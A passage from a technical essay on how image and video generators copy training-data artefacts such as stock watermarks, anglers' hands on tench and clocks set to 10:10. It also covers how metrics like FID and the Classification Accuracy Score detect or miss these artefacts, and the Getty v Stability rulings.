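Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim. The judge found that Stability had infringed the iStock mark through v1 models used on its own services, and the Getty Images mark through v2 models. These findings, which she called "historic and extremely limited in scope", depend on a few images in which the mark was clear enough. She rejected the claim that the model itself is an infringing copy of Getty's pictures, because it doesn't store or reproduce them.

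Getty and Stability both sought permission to appeal. On 16 December 2025, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the same High Court judge allowed Getty to appeal on copyright and refused Stability permission on trade marks. (CMS wrongly reports that Stability got permission on the copyright point.) Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal directly, as IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* explains. In 2026 Getty asked the Court of Appeal to hold Stability liable for infringing copyright in the UK, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. There seems to be no decision yet. The appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy" in the statute, so it is unlikely to change the findings about watermarks.

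### A mark on every clip

The problem was worse in video generators. For several years, many of them were trained on WebVid-10M, a collection of about ten million short captioned clips from the stock agency Shutterstock. Every clip in the collection has a watermark, and so does every clip generated by models trained only on it.

This is reproduction in its purest form, as the rate is 100% in the training data and 100% in the output. But the mark behaves quite differently from the ones in Stable Diffusion. One can measure how closely a mark is tied to a caption c by the ratio

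p_data(mark|c) / p_data(mark)

Suppose the iStock watermark appears on 1% of all pictures and on half of those captioned "vector art". It is then 50 times as common with that caption as it is overall, and anyone who compares captions will notice the difference. In WebVid, every clip has a watermark, whether it shows a beach or an office, so this ratio is 1 for every caption. Because the watermark doesn't correlate with anything in the dataset, it isn't a spurious correlation.

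Most of the methods in the earlier sections detect differences between labels, so they would miss a watermark that appears on every clip. A classifier can't use the mark to distinguish beaches from offices if both have it, and an image generated from that classifier may not show it. Giving rare combinations more weight doesn't help either, because the weight p(y) · p(a) / p(y, a) is 1 for every clip when every clip has the mark.

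Guidance also affects the two kinds of mark differently. In a model trained on WebVid, the predictions with and without the caption both contain the watermark, so the watermark largely cancels out of the difference that guidance amplifies. For "vector art", the simple arithmetic from the first section gives 0.5² / 0.01 = 25 for pictures with the mark and 0.5² / 0.99 = 0.25 for those without, so the mark would appear on 99% of the images. The real effect is probably smaller, but guidance could partly explain why some prompts produced the mark so reliably.

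People can notice a feature that every training picture shares only by comparing the collection with something outside it. Watermarks are easy to spot because people know that real beaches don't have writing across them. A slight colour cast or a tendency towards slow camera movements could go unnoticed for much longer.

Averaging many frames can reveal a feature that always appears in the same place. Suppose a pixel's brightness varies from frame to frame with a standard deviation of 60, on a scale from 0 to 255. In the average of 10,000 frames from different clips, the random variation shrinks to 60 / √10,000 = 0.6. A faint banner that brightens the pixel by 10 would stand out, while the varied scenes behind it would blur into grey. The average would also show other common features, such as brighter skies at the top, so a person still has to decide which features are artefacts.

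### Getting rid of it

One remedy is to erase the watermark from every clip before training. The removal software has to estimate what was behind the letters, and it tends to leave a blur. The blur is less conspicuous than a logo, but it is also in every clip, so the model learns to draw it, much as Abdulkadir's model learned the flat rectangles that covered the colour cards.

PixelDance, which generates video from text and a starting image, was trained on watermarked clips plus 500,000 clean ones, which made up only about 5% of the training set. Its developers reported that it then produced clips without a watermark, provided that the starting image had none.

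The starting image probably explains why so few clean clips were enough. A model given only text, and trained on clean and marked clips with similar captions, should still draw the watermark about 95% of the time. A starting image determines whether the watermark should appear, because in training every clip with a clean first frame was clean throughout and every clip with a marked first frame was marked. Before the clean clips were added, the model had no examples of video without a watermark. Afterwards the watermark was still very common, but its presence depended on the first frame, which the user controls. For a text-only model, labelling each training clip as marked or clean could give the user the same control.

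VideoBooth generates clips of a particular subject, such as a dog in a photograph the user supplies. To remove the watermark, it uses an extra module tuned on clean video. The main network can still be trained on WebVid, which is convenient if clean clips are scarce. But that network presumably still encodes the watermark, so watermark-free output depends on how well the module suppresses it.

AnimateDiff, which adds movement to an existing text-to-image model, needs no clean video. Its developers first trained a small adapter on single frames from WebVid, while the original network stayed fixed. In the layers it affects, the adapter changes the weights W to

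W + α · ABᵀ

where A and B are narrow matrices that the training adjusts, and α is 1. A single frame contains the watermark but no movement, so the adapter learns the mark, along with anything else that distinguishes these frames from the pictures the network already draws. The developers then fixed the adapter as well and trained a separate motion module on whole clips. Since the adapter already accounted for the mark, the motion module had little to gain from learning it. To generate a video, one sets α to 0, which removes the adapter and leaves the original weights with the motion module.

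The developers also lowered α from 1 to 0 in steps, and as they did, the watermark faded and the images looked better. This is fairly direct evidence that the adapter produced the watermark, because nothing else in the network changed. The test resembles the experiments that switched off units in the church generator, except that here training had put the unwanted feature in a removable part from the start.

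The published evidence for all of these remedies seems to consist of example clips and general statements. Nobody appears to have counted the remaining watermarks, although this would be much easier than counting hands because the mark's text and position are known. The usual quality scores can't replace such a count, since drawing the watermark improves them if the real clips used for comparison also come from WebVid.

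AnimateDiff's method works for the watermark because the mark is visible in a single frame. If most stock clips have slow, smooth camera movements, the motion module will learn those too, and removing the adapter won't change them. Removing it also won't fix faults in the original network. The developers used Stable Diffusion v1.5, the version that put a Getty mark on the picture of Donald Trump in jail, so a video without the Shutterstock mark could still have a Getty one.

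## Training and building classifiers from a generator to see what it learned

FID, the most common quality score for image generators, can reward a copied artefact just as the video scores can reward a copied watermark. To compute it, a program runs real and generated pictures through the Inception classifier and records 2,048 internal features for each picture. It then compares the two collections:

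FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^(1/2))

μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated pictures. The covariance matrices Σ_r and Σ_g describe how much each feature varies and which features rise together, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

With only one feature, the FID formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose this feature is 1 when a picture shows hands and 0 when it doesn't, and 70% of the real pictures of a fish show hands. A generator that draws hands 70% of the time scores 0, the best possible result. One that always draws hands scores 0.30, and one that never draws them scores 0.70. FID can therefore show that a generator has changed the rate of an artefact, but it can't reveal an artefact that the generator copies perfectly. Removing the artefact makes the score worse.

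Even a large change in one category would hardly affect FID, because researchers usually compute it over all of ImageNet's categories together. If the share of tench pictures with hands rose from 70% to 100%, the share of all pictures with hands would rise by only 0.03 percentage points. A separate FID for each category would be more sensitive, but Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) point out in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* that it would be unreliable with so few pictures per category.

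### Training on generated pictures

Ravuri and Vinyals test a generator by training a classifier on its output. They replace every ImageNet training photograph with a generated image for the same label, train a ResNet-50 on these images, and measure its accuracy on ImageNet's real validation photographs. They call this accuracy the Classification Accuracy Score (CAS). If the generator has learned what the photographs under each label look like, the classifier should be about as accurate as one trained on the real photographs.

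They compared BigGAN-deep with VQ-VAE-2, which learns to compress pictures into codes and then generates new codes. In the table, top-1 is the share of validation photographs that the classifier labels correctly on its first guess, and top-5 is the share for which the correct label is among its first five guesses.

| Training pictures | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.09 | 91.47 | 2.47 |
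| Photographs compressed and restored by VQ-VAE-2 | 69.90 | 89.46 | 8.69 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.83 | 77.59 | 38.05 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 42.65 | 65.92 | 11.78 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 39.07 | 62.97 | 7.42 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 5.11 | 13.24 | 20.75 |

A classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's best images had 41.6% lower top-1 accuracy and 27.9% lower top-5 accuracy than one trained on real photographs. The paper's abstract swaps these two figures. A classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images was much better than the BigGAN-deep one, although VQ-VAE-2's FID was more than three times as high.

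The second row of the table suggests one reason for the mismatch. The restored photographs look nearly identical to the originals and are nearly as useful for training, but their FID is worse than that of BigGAN-deep at truncation 1.0. FID is evidently very sensitive to slight changes that matter little for recognising the object.

Reducing the variety of generated pictures through truncation can make them worse for training a classifier. In this experiment, a truncation setting of 1.5 allows random numbers between −3 and 3, which is almost no truncation, while 0.2 allows only numbers between −0.4 and 0.4. At 0.2, the pictures had the highest Inception Score of all (339, compared with 332 for real photographs), but a classifier trained on them was right only 5% of the time. A classifier trained only on typical pictures learns little about the rest of the category.

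In the per-category CAS results, the classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's pictures recognised no validation photographs of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas. Small object size can't fully explain these failures, because a hot-air balloon often fills much of the picture. In six categories, including red fox, squirrel monkey and strawberry, the classifier did slightly better than one trained on photographs. Most of these have a distinctive texture, which fits BigGAN's success with dogs. VQ-VAE-2 scored above 0% in every category and beat BigGAN-deep in 87.6% of them.

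A low CAS shows that a generator has missed something, but a high one doesn't prove that it has learned the distribution. A generator that reproduced its training photographs would score as well as the photographs. A generator that produced a perfect picture half the time and static the other half could also score as well, because the static needn't stop the classifier from learning from the good pictures. The score also doesn't measure confidence, so a classifier that gives the right label a probability of 51% scores the same as one that gives it 100%.

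### Scores since BigGAN

Diffusion models have since surpassed BigGAN-deep's score. Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, fine-tuned Google's text-to-image model Imagen on ImageNet and reached a CAS of 69.24%, less than four points below the score for real photographs. The best earlier diffusion model in their comparison had reached 63.02%. They got the best results with very little guidance, and sampling settings that improved FID usually improved CAS too. FID may therefore be a reasonable guide for choosing settings within one diffusion model, although it barely correlated with CAS across BigGAN-deep's truncation levels.

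Generating more pictures helps too. *Real-Fake* (2023) reports 76.00% accuracy for a classifier trained on ten times as many generated pictures as ImageNet has photographs, 3.6 points below the result with real data. The gap has nearly closed on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten categories. In 2019, a classifier trained on BigGAN's pictures reached 71.87%, against 92.58% for one trained on real pictures. A classifier trained on pictures from a diffusion model in *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reached 91.6%, against 92.5%.

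The 2025 and 2026 scores for the full ImageNet are lower, because they come from text-to-image models that nobody had fine-tuned on it. The best result for 2025 is 55.1%, from Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, where the same kind of classifier reached 82.6% with real photographs. They used an early version of Stable Diffusion and kept adding pictures that the classifier found difficult. During denoising, their sampler follows the gradient of the classifier's uncertainty,

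H = −Σ f(y|x) · log f(y|x)

where f(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to label y. This works against the pull towards typical pictures. For "school bus", it first produced buses in unusual colours, and later buses with unusual shapes or seen from unusual angles. In a controlled comparison, 640,000 pictures chosen this way were more useful than 13 million generated in advance.

*Fast and Useful* (Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models with a ResNet-50. Images from FLUX.2-klein, which needs only four denoising steps, gave an accuracy of 8.4%. The slower model behind it gave 37.2% when run without guidance. The much older Stable Diffusion 2.1, also run without guidance, did best at 44.1%. The researchers then trained a small add-on that corrects only the fast model's first step to match where the slower, unguided model would be at that point. This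 raised the fast model's accuracy to 34.2%. On a smaller set of 100 categories, an add-on trained to match the unguided model gave 43.2%, and one trained to match a strongly guided model gave 20.1%. Guidance therefore seems to account for much of the loss of accuracy.

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, found a similar pattern across 13 text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. When the prompt was just the category's name, classifiers trained on pictures from newer models were generally worse, although those models followed prompts better and produced better-looking pictures. Classifiers trained on the generated pictures did badly on photographs, even though a classifier trained on photographs recognised the generated pictures relatively well. The pictures were individually recognisable but covered too little of the variety in real photographs.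 Using detailed captions of real photographs as prompts restored some of that variety but did much less to improve fine texture, which was also a weakness.

Part of the texture problem comes from the model's architecture. Stable Diffusion, like VQ-VAE-2, works on a compressed version of the picture. Compressing and restoring real photographs with Stable Diffusion's compression network lowered a classifier's accuracy from 73.0% to 70.5%, and from 51.6% to 37.6% for classifiers that received only the fine detail.

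### Anglers in the validation pictures

All these scores depend on ImageNet's validation photographs, which were collected in the same way as its training photographs and so share their correlations. In Luccioni and Rolnick's count, 61.6% of the validation pictures for the tench's group of fish show people. If a classifier recognised a tench only by the angler, and other fish held by anglers didn't confuse it, it would be right on about 60% of tench photographs, well above the 42.65% that a classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's pictures achieved on average. A generator that draws hands on every tench, as in BigGAN's published samples, could therefore do well on this category.

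CAS can detect some amplification. If a generator always drew tench with hands, a classifier trained on its images might misclassify validation images that show the fish alone. But a generator that copied the rate of hands exactly would not be penalised. One that drew hands less often might even score lower, because the classifier would learn less about a cue that helps on the validation set.

Replacing the validation photographs with generated pictures as well would be worse, because accuracy on generated pictures can't guarantee accuracy on photographs. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) proved that if a generator leaves part of the real distribution uncovered, a flexible enough classifier can be almost perfect on generated pictures and almost always wrong on the uncovered real ones. They also used 32,200 generated counterparts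 of ImageNet photographs to build an extreme example, a classifier that was wrong on 0.5% of the generated pictures and 99.25% of the real ones. They designed it to fail this way. Among classifiers trained normally, those that did better on generated pictures also tended to do better on real ones.

### Photographs that break the correlation

A better test uses photographs in which the usual surroundings don't reveal the label. ObjectNet, a dataset made only for testing, shows everyday objects against varied backgrounds and from different angles, and shares 113 categories with ImageNet. A ResNet-152 that correctly labels 78.6% of ImageNet's validation photographs labels only 30.0% correctly on ObjectNet. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (Mao, Cha and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a classifier labelled a broom "ladle" because a hand was holding it. Hands often hold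 ladles in ImageNet, much as they hold tench.

Mao and colleagues used ObjectNet to test whether BigGAN's pictures can weaken spurious correlations. Ordinary samples should repeat these correlations, so they also steered BigGAN. They found the main directions in which its internal features vary, many of which change the viewpoint or background in much the same way for every category, and shifted each picture by a random amount along these directions. Because the shifts don't depend on the label, they weaken the correlation between an object and its usual surroundings.

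Adding ordinary BigGAN pictures to a ResNet-18's training photographs raised its accuracy on ObjectNet only from 20.48% to 20.63%, while adding steered pictures raised it to 22.07%. When training also varied the photographs' colours and rotation, accuracy was 24.42% without BigGAN pictures, 23.72% with ordinary ones and 25.71% with steered ones. Steering gave small gains in both cases, as expected.

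Mao and colleagues also trained classifiers on BigGAN's pictures alone and tested them on the usual validation photographs. At the same truncation, steering raised the classification accuracy score (CAS) from 39.07% to 45.06%. This shows that CAS can improve when a generator's pictures become more varied, but we can't tell from CAS alone whether the correlations became weaker.

Researchers have tested classifiers trained only on generated pictures on several other test sets. ImageNet-V2 is a remake of the ImageNet validation set. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 mislabelled them. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues compared their classifier with one trained on photographs and with one from *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023) that was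 trained on 64 million generated pictures. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Test set | 1.3 million photographs | 64 million generated pictures | 9.1 million generated, chosen for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 82.6 | 54 | 55.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.9 | 46.0 | 49.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.5 | 32.4 | 36.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 44.6 | 52.5 | 57.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 29.4 | 9.4 | 13.4 |

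Classifiers trained on the generated pictures did better than those trained on photographs at labelling renditions and, when the generated pictures were chosen for difficulty, sketches. The simpler explanation seems to be that Stable Diffusion also learned from drawings and paintings on the web, and some of its pictures may resemble them. This fits with the advantage disappearing on ImageNet-A, which contains real photographs that are difficult to label. Another possibility is that the classifiers relied less on the surroundings, which sketches often lack. These test sets are most informative when the generator learned only from ImageNet.

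### Choosing the label under which the picture is most probable

Training a separate classifier is an indirect way to find out what a generator has learned. A class-conditional generator can also classify pictures itself by Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) · p(y′)

where the sum runs over all labels y′. If all labels are equally common, the best guess is the label that makes the picture most probable. Few generators can compute p(x|y) exactly, but PixelCNN, which draws a picture one pixel at a time, is one of them. Ravuri and Vinyals tried both methods with it on CIFAR-10. Bayes' rule gave an accuracy of 60.05%, and a classifier trained on PixelCNN's pictures gave 64.02%, so in this case the two methods roughly agreed.

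Li and colleagues, whose results for birds and tissue slides came up in connection with BigGAN, used diffusion models in this way. They approximate

log p(x|y) ≈ −average of ‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε‖²

where ε_θ(x_t, y) is the network's prediction of the noise ε in the noisy picture x_t. The average runs over several noises and noise levels. They trained each diffusion model from scratch with standard settings and told it nothing about which correlations to avoid. For a dataset of online comments, they used a language model that receives the label first and then predicts the comment word by word.

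The table compares these generative classifiers with ordinary ones. The "hard" columns give accuracy on the group with the worst results. For the tissue dataset, they give accuracy on slides from a new hospital, and for the satellite pictures, accuracy on the worst region in a later period.

| Dataset | Ordinary, usual test | Generative, usual test | Ordinary, hard test | Generative, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
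| Birds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Tissue slides | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite pictures | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| Online comments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did better on all five hard tests, but their advantage isn't always as large as it looks here. On CelebA, an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of blond and non-blond faces scored 68.9% on the hard test and 94.1% on the usual one. On the comments, the generative classifier lost more than ten points on the usual test.

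The diffusion models have 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50, so size could explain some of the results. However, larger ordinary networks did no better on the birds, and the generative model for comments was smaller than the ordinary one. The advantage could also come from better features that a network learns by generating text. Li and colleagues tested this by training one network to predict the comment and then its label. Accuracy on the hard comments stayed at about 35%, compared with 61.4% when the label came first. The advantage therefore seems to depend on predicting the whole comment from its label.

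### Reproducing a correlation without depending on it

A diffusion model trained on these birds presumably also generates most waterbirds against water. It can still correctly classify many waterbirds on land, because a model can reproduce a correlation in its images while giving it little weight in classification.

Suppose hands appear in 70% of tench pictures and 10% of pictures in some other, equally common category. A recognisable fish shape appears in 95% of tench pictures and 0.1% of the others. Suppose also that within each category the two features are independent. For a picture of a fish without hands, the odds in favour of "tench" are

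(0.95 / 0.001) · (0.3 / 0.9) ≈ 317

For hands without a fish, they are

(0.05 / 0.999) · (0.7 / 0.1) ≈ 0.35

so the other label is about three times as likely. A generator that has learned these rates draws hands in 70% of its tench pictures, and yet it labels both of these pictures correctly. Missing hands count against "tench", but only by a factor of three, while the fish counts in its favour by a factor of 950.

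Even amplification might do little harm here. If the generator drew hands on 98% of its tench, the odds for the fish without hands would fall to about 21 to 1, which still favours the right label. But at 100% they would fall to zero, because the model would assign zero probability to a tench without hands. The method therefore needs at least a few exceptions in the training pictures.

A perfectly trained ordinary classifier would arrive at the same odds, so the difference lies in what training achieves in practice. Li and colleagues used the online comments to measure how early an ordinary classifier stops learning from examples that fit the correlation. The gradient from such comments soon shrank towards zero in the ordinary classifier, but stayed large and grew slightly in the generative one.

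They also studied a simple case in which one can calculate how much weight each feature gets. The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature equals y plus random variation with standard deviation σ, and the spurious feature has the same sign as y 90% of the time. Their generative method, linear discriminant analysis, models each class as a bell-shaped cloud. If the features vary independently within a class, each one gets the weight

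w = (difference between the two class averages) / (variance within a class)

With σ = 0.15, the core feature has a weight of 2 / 0.0225 ≈ 89. If the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1, its class averages are 0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36, so its weight is 1.6 / 0.36 ≈ 4.4. The model still uses the spurious feature, but gives it only about a twentieth of the core feature's weight. In the experiment, which added 1,024 features of pure noise, this method put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression, its ordinary counterpart, needed thousands.

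The advantage depends on how consistent the core feature is. With σ = 0.6, the core feature's weight falls to 2 / 0.36 ≈ 5.6, little more than the spurious feature's 4.4. By this calculation, the model would be wrong about 37% of the time when the two features disagree, compared with about 5% if it used the core feature alone. In the experiment, the generative method did consistently worse than logistic regression at this setting. If the fish varies a lot between pictures but the angler looks much the same in all of them, a generative classifier could rely heavily on the angler too.

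Classifiers built from generators do not always handle unfamiliar photographs better than ordinary classifiers do. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) applied the same method to DiT, the ImageNet-trained diffusion model that draws anglers in most of its tench images. DiT labelled 79.1% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, compared with 76.7% for a ResNet-50, but on ObjectNet it scored 33.9% to the ResNet-50's 36.4%. On ImageNet-A it reached 30.2%, well above the 4.7% of a ResNet-101. (The ResNet-50 scored 0.0% there, but this isn't a fair comparison because the collection was chosen from pictures it got wrong.) ObjectNet varies the angle as well as the background, and an object seen from an unusual angle may be improbable under every label, including the right one. The overall score doesn't show how much of DiT's error comes from the angle and how much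 from the background.

One could use DiT in the same way to test whether it recognises a tench without an angler. It could label the 40 photographs of tench in nets from the earlier test of an ordinary classifier. Nobody seems to have published such a result. The method is slow because the network has to process every noisy version of a photograph once for each label. With 1,000 labels and 100 noisy versions, that makes 100,000 runs per photograph, which would still be manageable for 40 photographs.

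## Clocks at ten past ten and full wine glasses: prompts in place of labels

A class-conditional generator takes only a category label, so a user can't ask it for a tench without an angler. Text-to-image models let users specify such details in a prompt. This often works, but some features kept appearing even when users asked for something else. When Analytics India Magazine asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for a clock showing 6:30, both images showed 10:10. Models of that period also failed to draw a wine glass filled to the brim.

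### Why the clocks show 10:10

According to *Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches* (Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues, 2017), watch advertisements have commonly shown 10:10 since the 1950s. In the 1920s and 1930s they usually showed 8:20. Both settings are symmetrical and keep the hands off the logo, but 10:10 looks more like a smile. Karim and colleagues showed 46 people photographs of 20 watches, each set to 10:10, 11:30 and 8:20. They found the watches more pleasant at 10:10, and none noticed that only three times appeared.

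The usual explanation for generated clocks showing 10:10 is that the models learned from photographs of clocks and watches set to that time. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted how many clocks in a training set show 10:10. Digital Camera World's *Why are AI-generated images of clocks always set to 10 past 10?* calls the explanation a "layman's guess". In the article's brief test of Adobe Firefly, clocks showed other times much more often than watches did, as we would expect if the habit comes from watch advertising. The same time appears in images from many developers' models, so a flaw in one network's design is an unlikely cause. Without a count for the training pictures, we can't tell whether the models reproduce the rate of 10:10 or amplify it.

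Such a count would be feasible. *It's About Time* (Yang, Xie and Zisserman, 2021) describes a program that finds and reads clocks in ordinary photographs, getting the time right to within a minute in about 80% of them. To test it, the researchers labelled more than 3,200 clock photographs by hand. They didn't report how many of those photographs show 10:10, and everyday photographs would be weak evidence about advertisements. Running the program on a sample of training pictures with "watch" in the caption would give a first estimate.

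### Asking for three other times

*It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested 52 models on one commercial platform in October 2026. Every prompt asked for three identical wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks in a row. One version of the prompt mentioned no time. Another gave the times 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in digits, and a third described the hands in words ("the minute hand points exactly at the 7"). The last version added a drawing of three plain dials with the hands in the right places.

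Two AI models read each clock without being given its prompt or the name of the image model that produced it, and their readings agreed on 96% of the dials. A clock counted as correct if the minute hand was within five minutes of the target and the hour hand within 0.6 hours.

When the prompt gave no time, 72% of all the clocks showed about 10:10. A clock stopped at a random moment would show that time about 1% of the time. The table gives the results for the 20 newest models. Eighteen of them received all four versions, and the other two couldn't accept a drawing as input.

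| Prompt | Images with all three clocks correct | Images with all three at 10:10 | Single clocks at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% | 74% |
| Time in digits | 34% | 21% | 25% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% | 22% |
| Description plus drawing | 75% | 2% | 5% |

When the prompt gave the time in digits, far fewer images showed 10:10, but only a third of the images were fully correct. Carefully describing the hands worked no better than giving digits. Among the models that could use the drawing, it raised the share of correct images by 37 percentage points compared with digits.

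The models varied widely around the average. With digits, 43% of single clocks were correct, and 34% of images had all three clocks correct. If each clock had the same independent chance of being right, only about 8% of images would have three correct clocks. A few models got nearly everything right, while 11 of the 20 never produced a fully correct image from the digits.

### A default or an inability

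To tell whether a user can get rid of 10:10, we need its rate both under a neutral prompt and when the prompt asks for another time. If p_gen(10:10|clock) is high but p_gen(10:10|clock showing 2:35) is near zero, 10:10 is merely the model's default. If both are high, asking for another time doesn't help. The table shows five models that behaved differently.

| Model | Clocks at 10:10, no time given | Correct images, digits | Correct images, words | Correct images, words and drawing |
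|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Krea 2 | 21 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Seedream 5 Pro nearly always drew 10:10 when the prompt didn't specify a time, but it got every clock right when the prompt gave the time in digits, so 10:10 is only a default for this model. MAI Image 2.5 drew every clock at 10:10 with all three text-only prompts, but got every clock right when it was given the drawing. It can evidently draw other times, but the text had no effect on where it put the hands.

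Ideogram 4.5 rarely drew 10:10 but never produced a fully correct image from text alone, so a strong default to that time can't be the main reason for its failures. Krea 2 failed even when given the drawing as a reference. It may be unable to place the hands correctly, or it may just have difficulty using a reference picture.

In an earlier trial, Seedream 4 4K printed the requested times in the watches' date windows while all the hands stayed at 10:10. The model clearly responded to the requested times, but it drew them as text instead of setting the hands to match.

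Some models also copied the drawing's plain style, which may have helped if a simple dial is easier to draw correctly. Cazzaniga suggests attaching a diagram without hands as a control, which would separate the effect of the style from that of the hands.

### Angles in place of words

In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) tried to make the hands of generated clocks show the requested time. They first tested four older models, Flux.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion, on 48 times. A clock passed if both hands were within 6° of the right position, which is one minute for the minute hand. Fewer than 1% of the clocks passed, while a clock set at random would pass about 0.3% of the time. The hands were off by about 90° on average, as one would expect if the requested time made no difference.

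They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,406 artificial clock pictures that covered almost every minute of the dial, with 10:10 rarer than the average time. Accuracy still stayed below 1% with the time written in the prompt. The advertisements may well explain why models prefer 10:10, but fine-tuning on a more even set of pictures, at least one of this size, did not make the model follow the text.

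Their own method gives the model the angles directly. For a time of h hours and m minutes, the hands point at

θ_h = 30° · (h + m/60) and θ_m = 6° · m

measured clockwise from 12, so 7:15 becomes 217.5° and 90°. The program turns each angle into the pair (sin θ, cos θ). This keeps 359° and 1° close together, as they are on the dial, whereas the plain numbers are far apart. A small network converts the pairs into two artificial words, and the prompt then asks for "a … hour hand and a … minute hand" with one of these words in each gap.

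Accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on which program read the clocks, and human readers put it at 75%. With plain numbers instead of the sine and cosine, it stayed below 1%. During training, the researchers usually restricted each artificial word's influence to the part of the picture with the hand or the clock. Without any such restriction, accuracy was only about 10%, so the model apparently needed help learning which part of the picture each word referred to.

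The older models had the same trouble drawing a requested fraction of a pizza or pie. They came within a tenth of the target about 20% of the time, as often as a program that always drew half would, and the amount they drew had almost no correlation with the amount requested. The method based on angles came within a tenth 89.5% of the time.

### Full to the brim

Wine glasses are usually filled to a certain level, just as watches in advertisements are usually set to a certain time. In November 2026, OpenRouter's *Media benchmarks*, a set of test prompts for comparing image models, still included a full wine glass. The stated reason is that almost every wine photograph in the training data shows a glass a third full. Like the claim about clocks, this doesn't seem to be based on a count.

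The captions may add to the problem. In ordinary speech, "a full glass of wine" usually means a normal serving. If captions use the phrase this way, a model that has learned them correctly will draw a glass a third full when asked for a full one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because "filled to the brim" is unambiguous and worked no better in the tests for Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses*.

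Rapidata, a company that sells human feedback for AI training, published these tests in July 2025. Flux and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to draw a completely full glass. GPT-4o's glasses were either almost full or full to the brim. The post shows examples but gives no success rates, and nobody seems to have tested wine glasses as systematically as Cazzaniga tested clocks.

Rapidata then trained Stable Diffusion on comparisons. The model generated two images for the prompt, a judge chose the better one, and training made images like the chosen one more likely. This works without photographs of full glasses, as long as some of the generated glasses are a little fuller than others. The judges followed a list of criteria, such as exactly one glass, a visible bowl and wine inside. After 12,800 pairs the model generated full glasses, whether the judges were people or GPT-4o. But GPT-4o often missed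 when the edge of the image cut off the bowl, and the model trained on its choices began to generate cropped glasses.

Another training method produced completely full glasses, but the drink looked more like beer. Rapidata remarks that it seems easier to get models to fill a wine glass with beer than with wine. Photographs of brimming glasses probably show beer much more often, so training a model to draw fuller glasses can also make it draw beer. This is itself a spurious correlation, between how full a glass is and which drink is in it.

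### Why some models improved

Users reported that GPT-4o, DALL-E 3's successor, could generate full wine glasses, for instance in the OpenAI forum thread *Why Can’t ChatGPT*. Liverpool Hope University credited GPT-4o with understanding concepts like "fullness". The pictures can't establish that, because targeted training can also produce full glasses, as Rapidata's experiment shows. A hobbyist, dogud, tried such training on FLUX with a few poor photographs in *full-wine-glass*.

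By then the prompt was so famous that a developer could have trained on it deliberately. But GPT-4o also improved on requests that few people had heard of. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) repeated odd prompts from the previous year. One asked for a sketch of a ladder with a label on one of the parts people stand on. It had failed three times in November 2024 and succeeded in July 2025. This suggests a broader improvement but doesn't identify the cause.

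One possible remedy is better training data. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) proposes synthetic pictures and new captions for prompts about full and empty containers. Another is to have a language model work out what the picture should contain before it is drawn. The best evidence on this approach comes from *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which presents 1,092 scenarios in three versions. The first version follows the ordinary laws of nature or society, the second changes a law and describes the visible result, and the third changes the law but leaves the model to work out the result.

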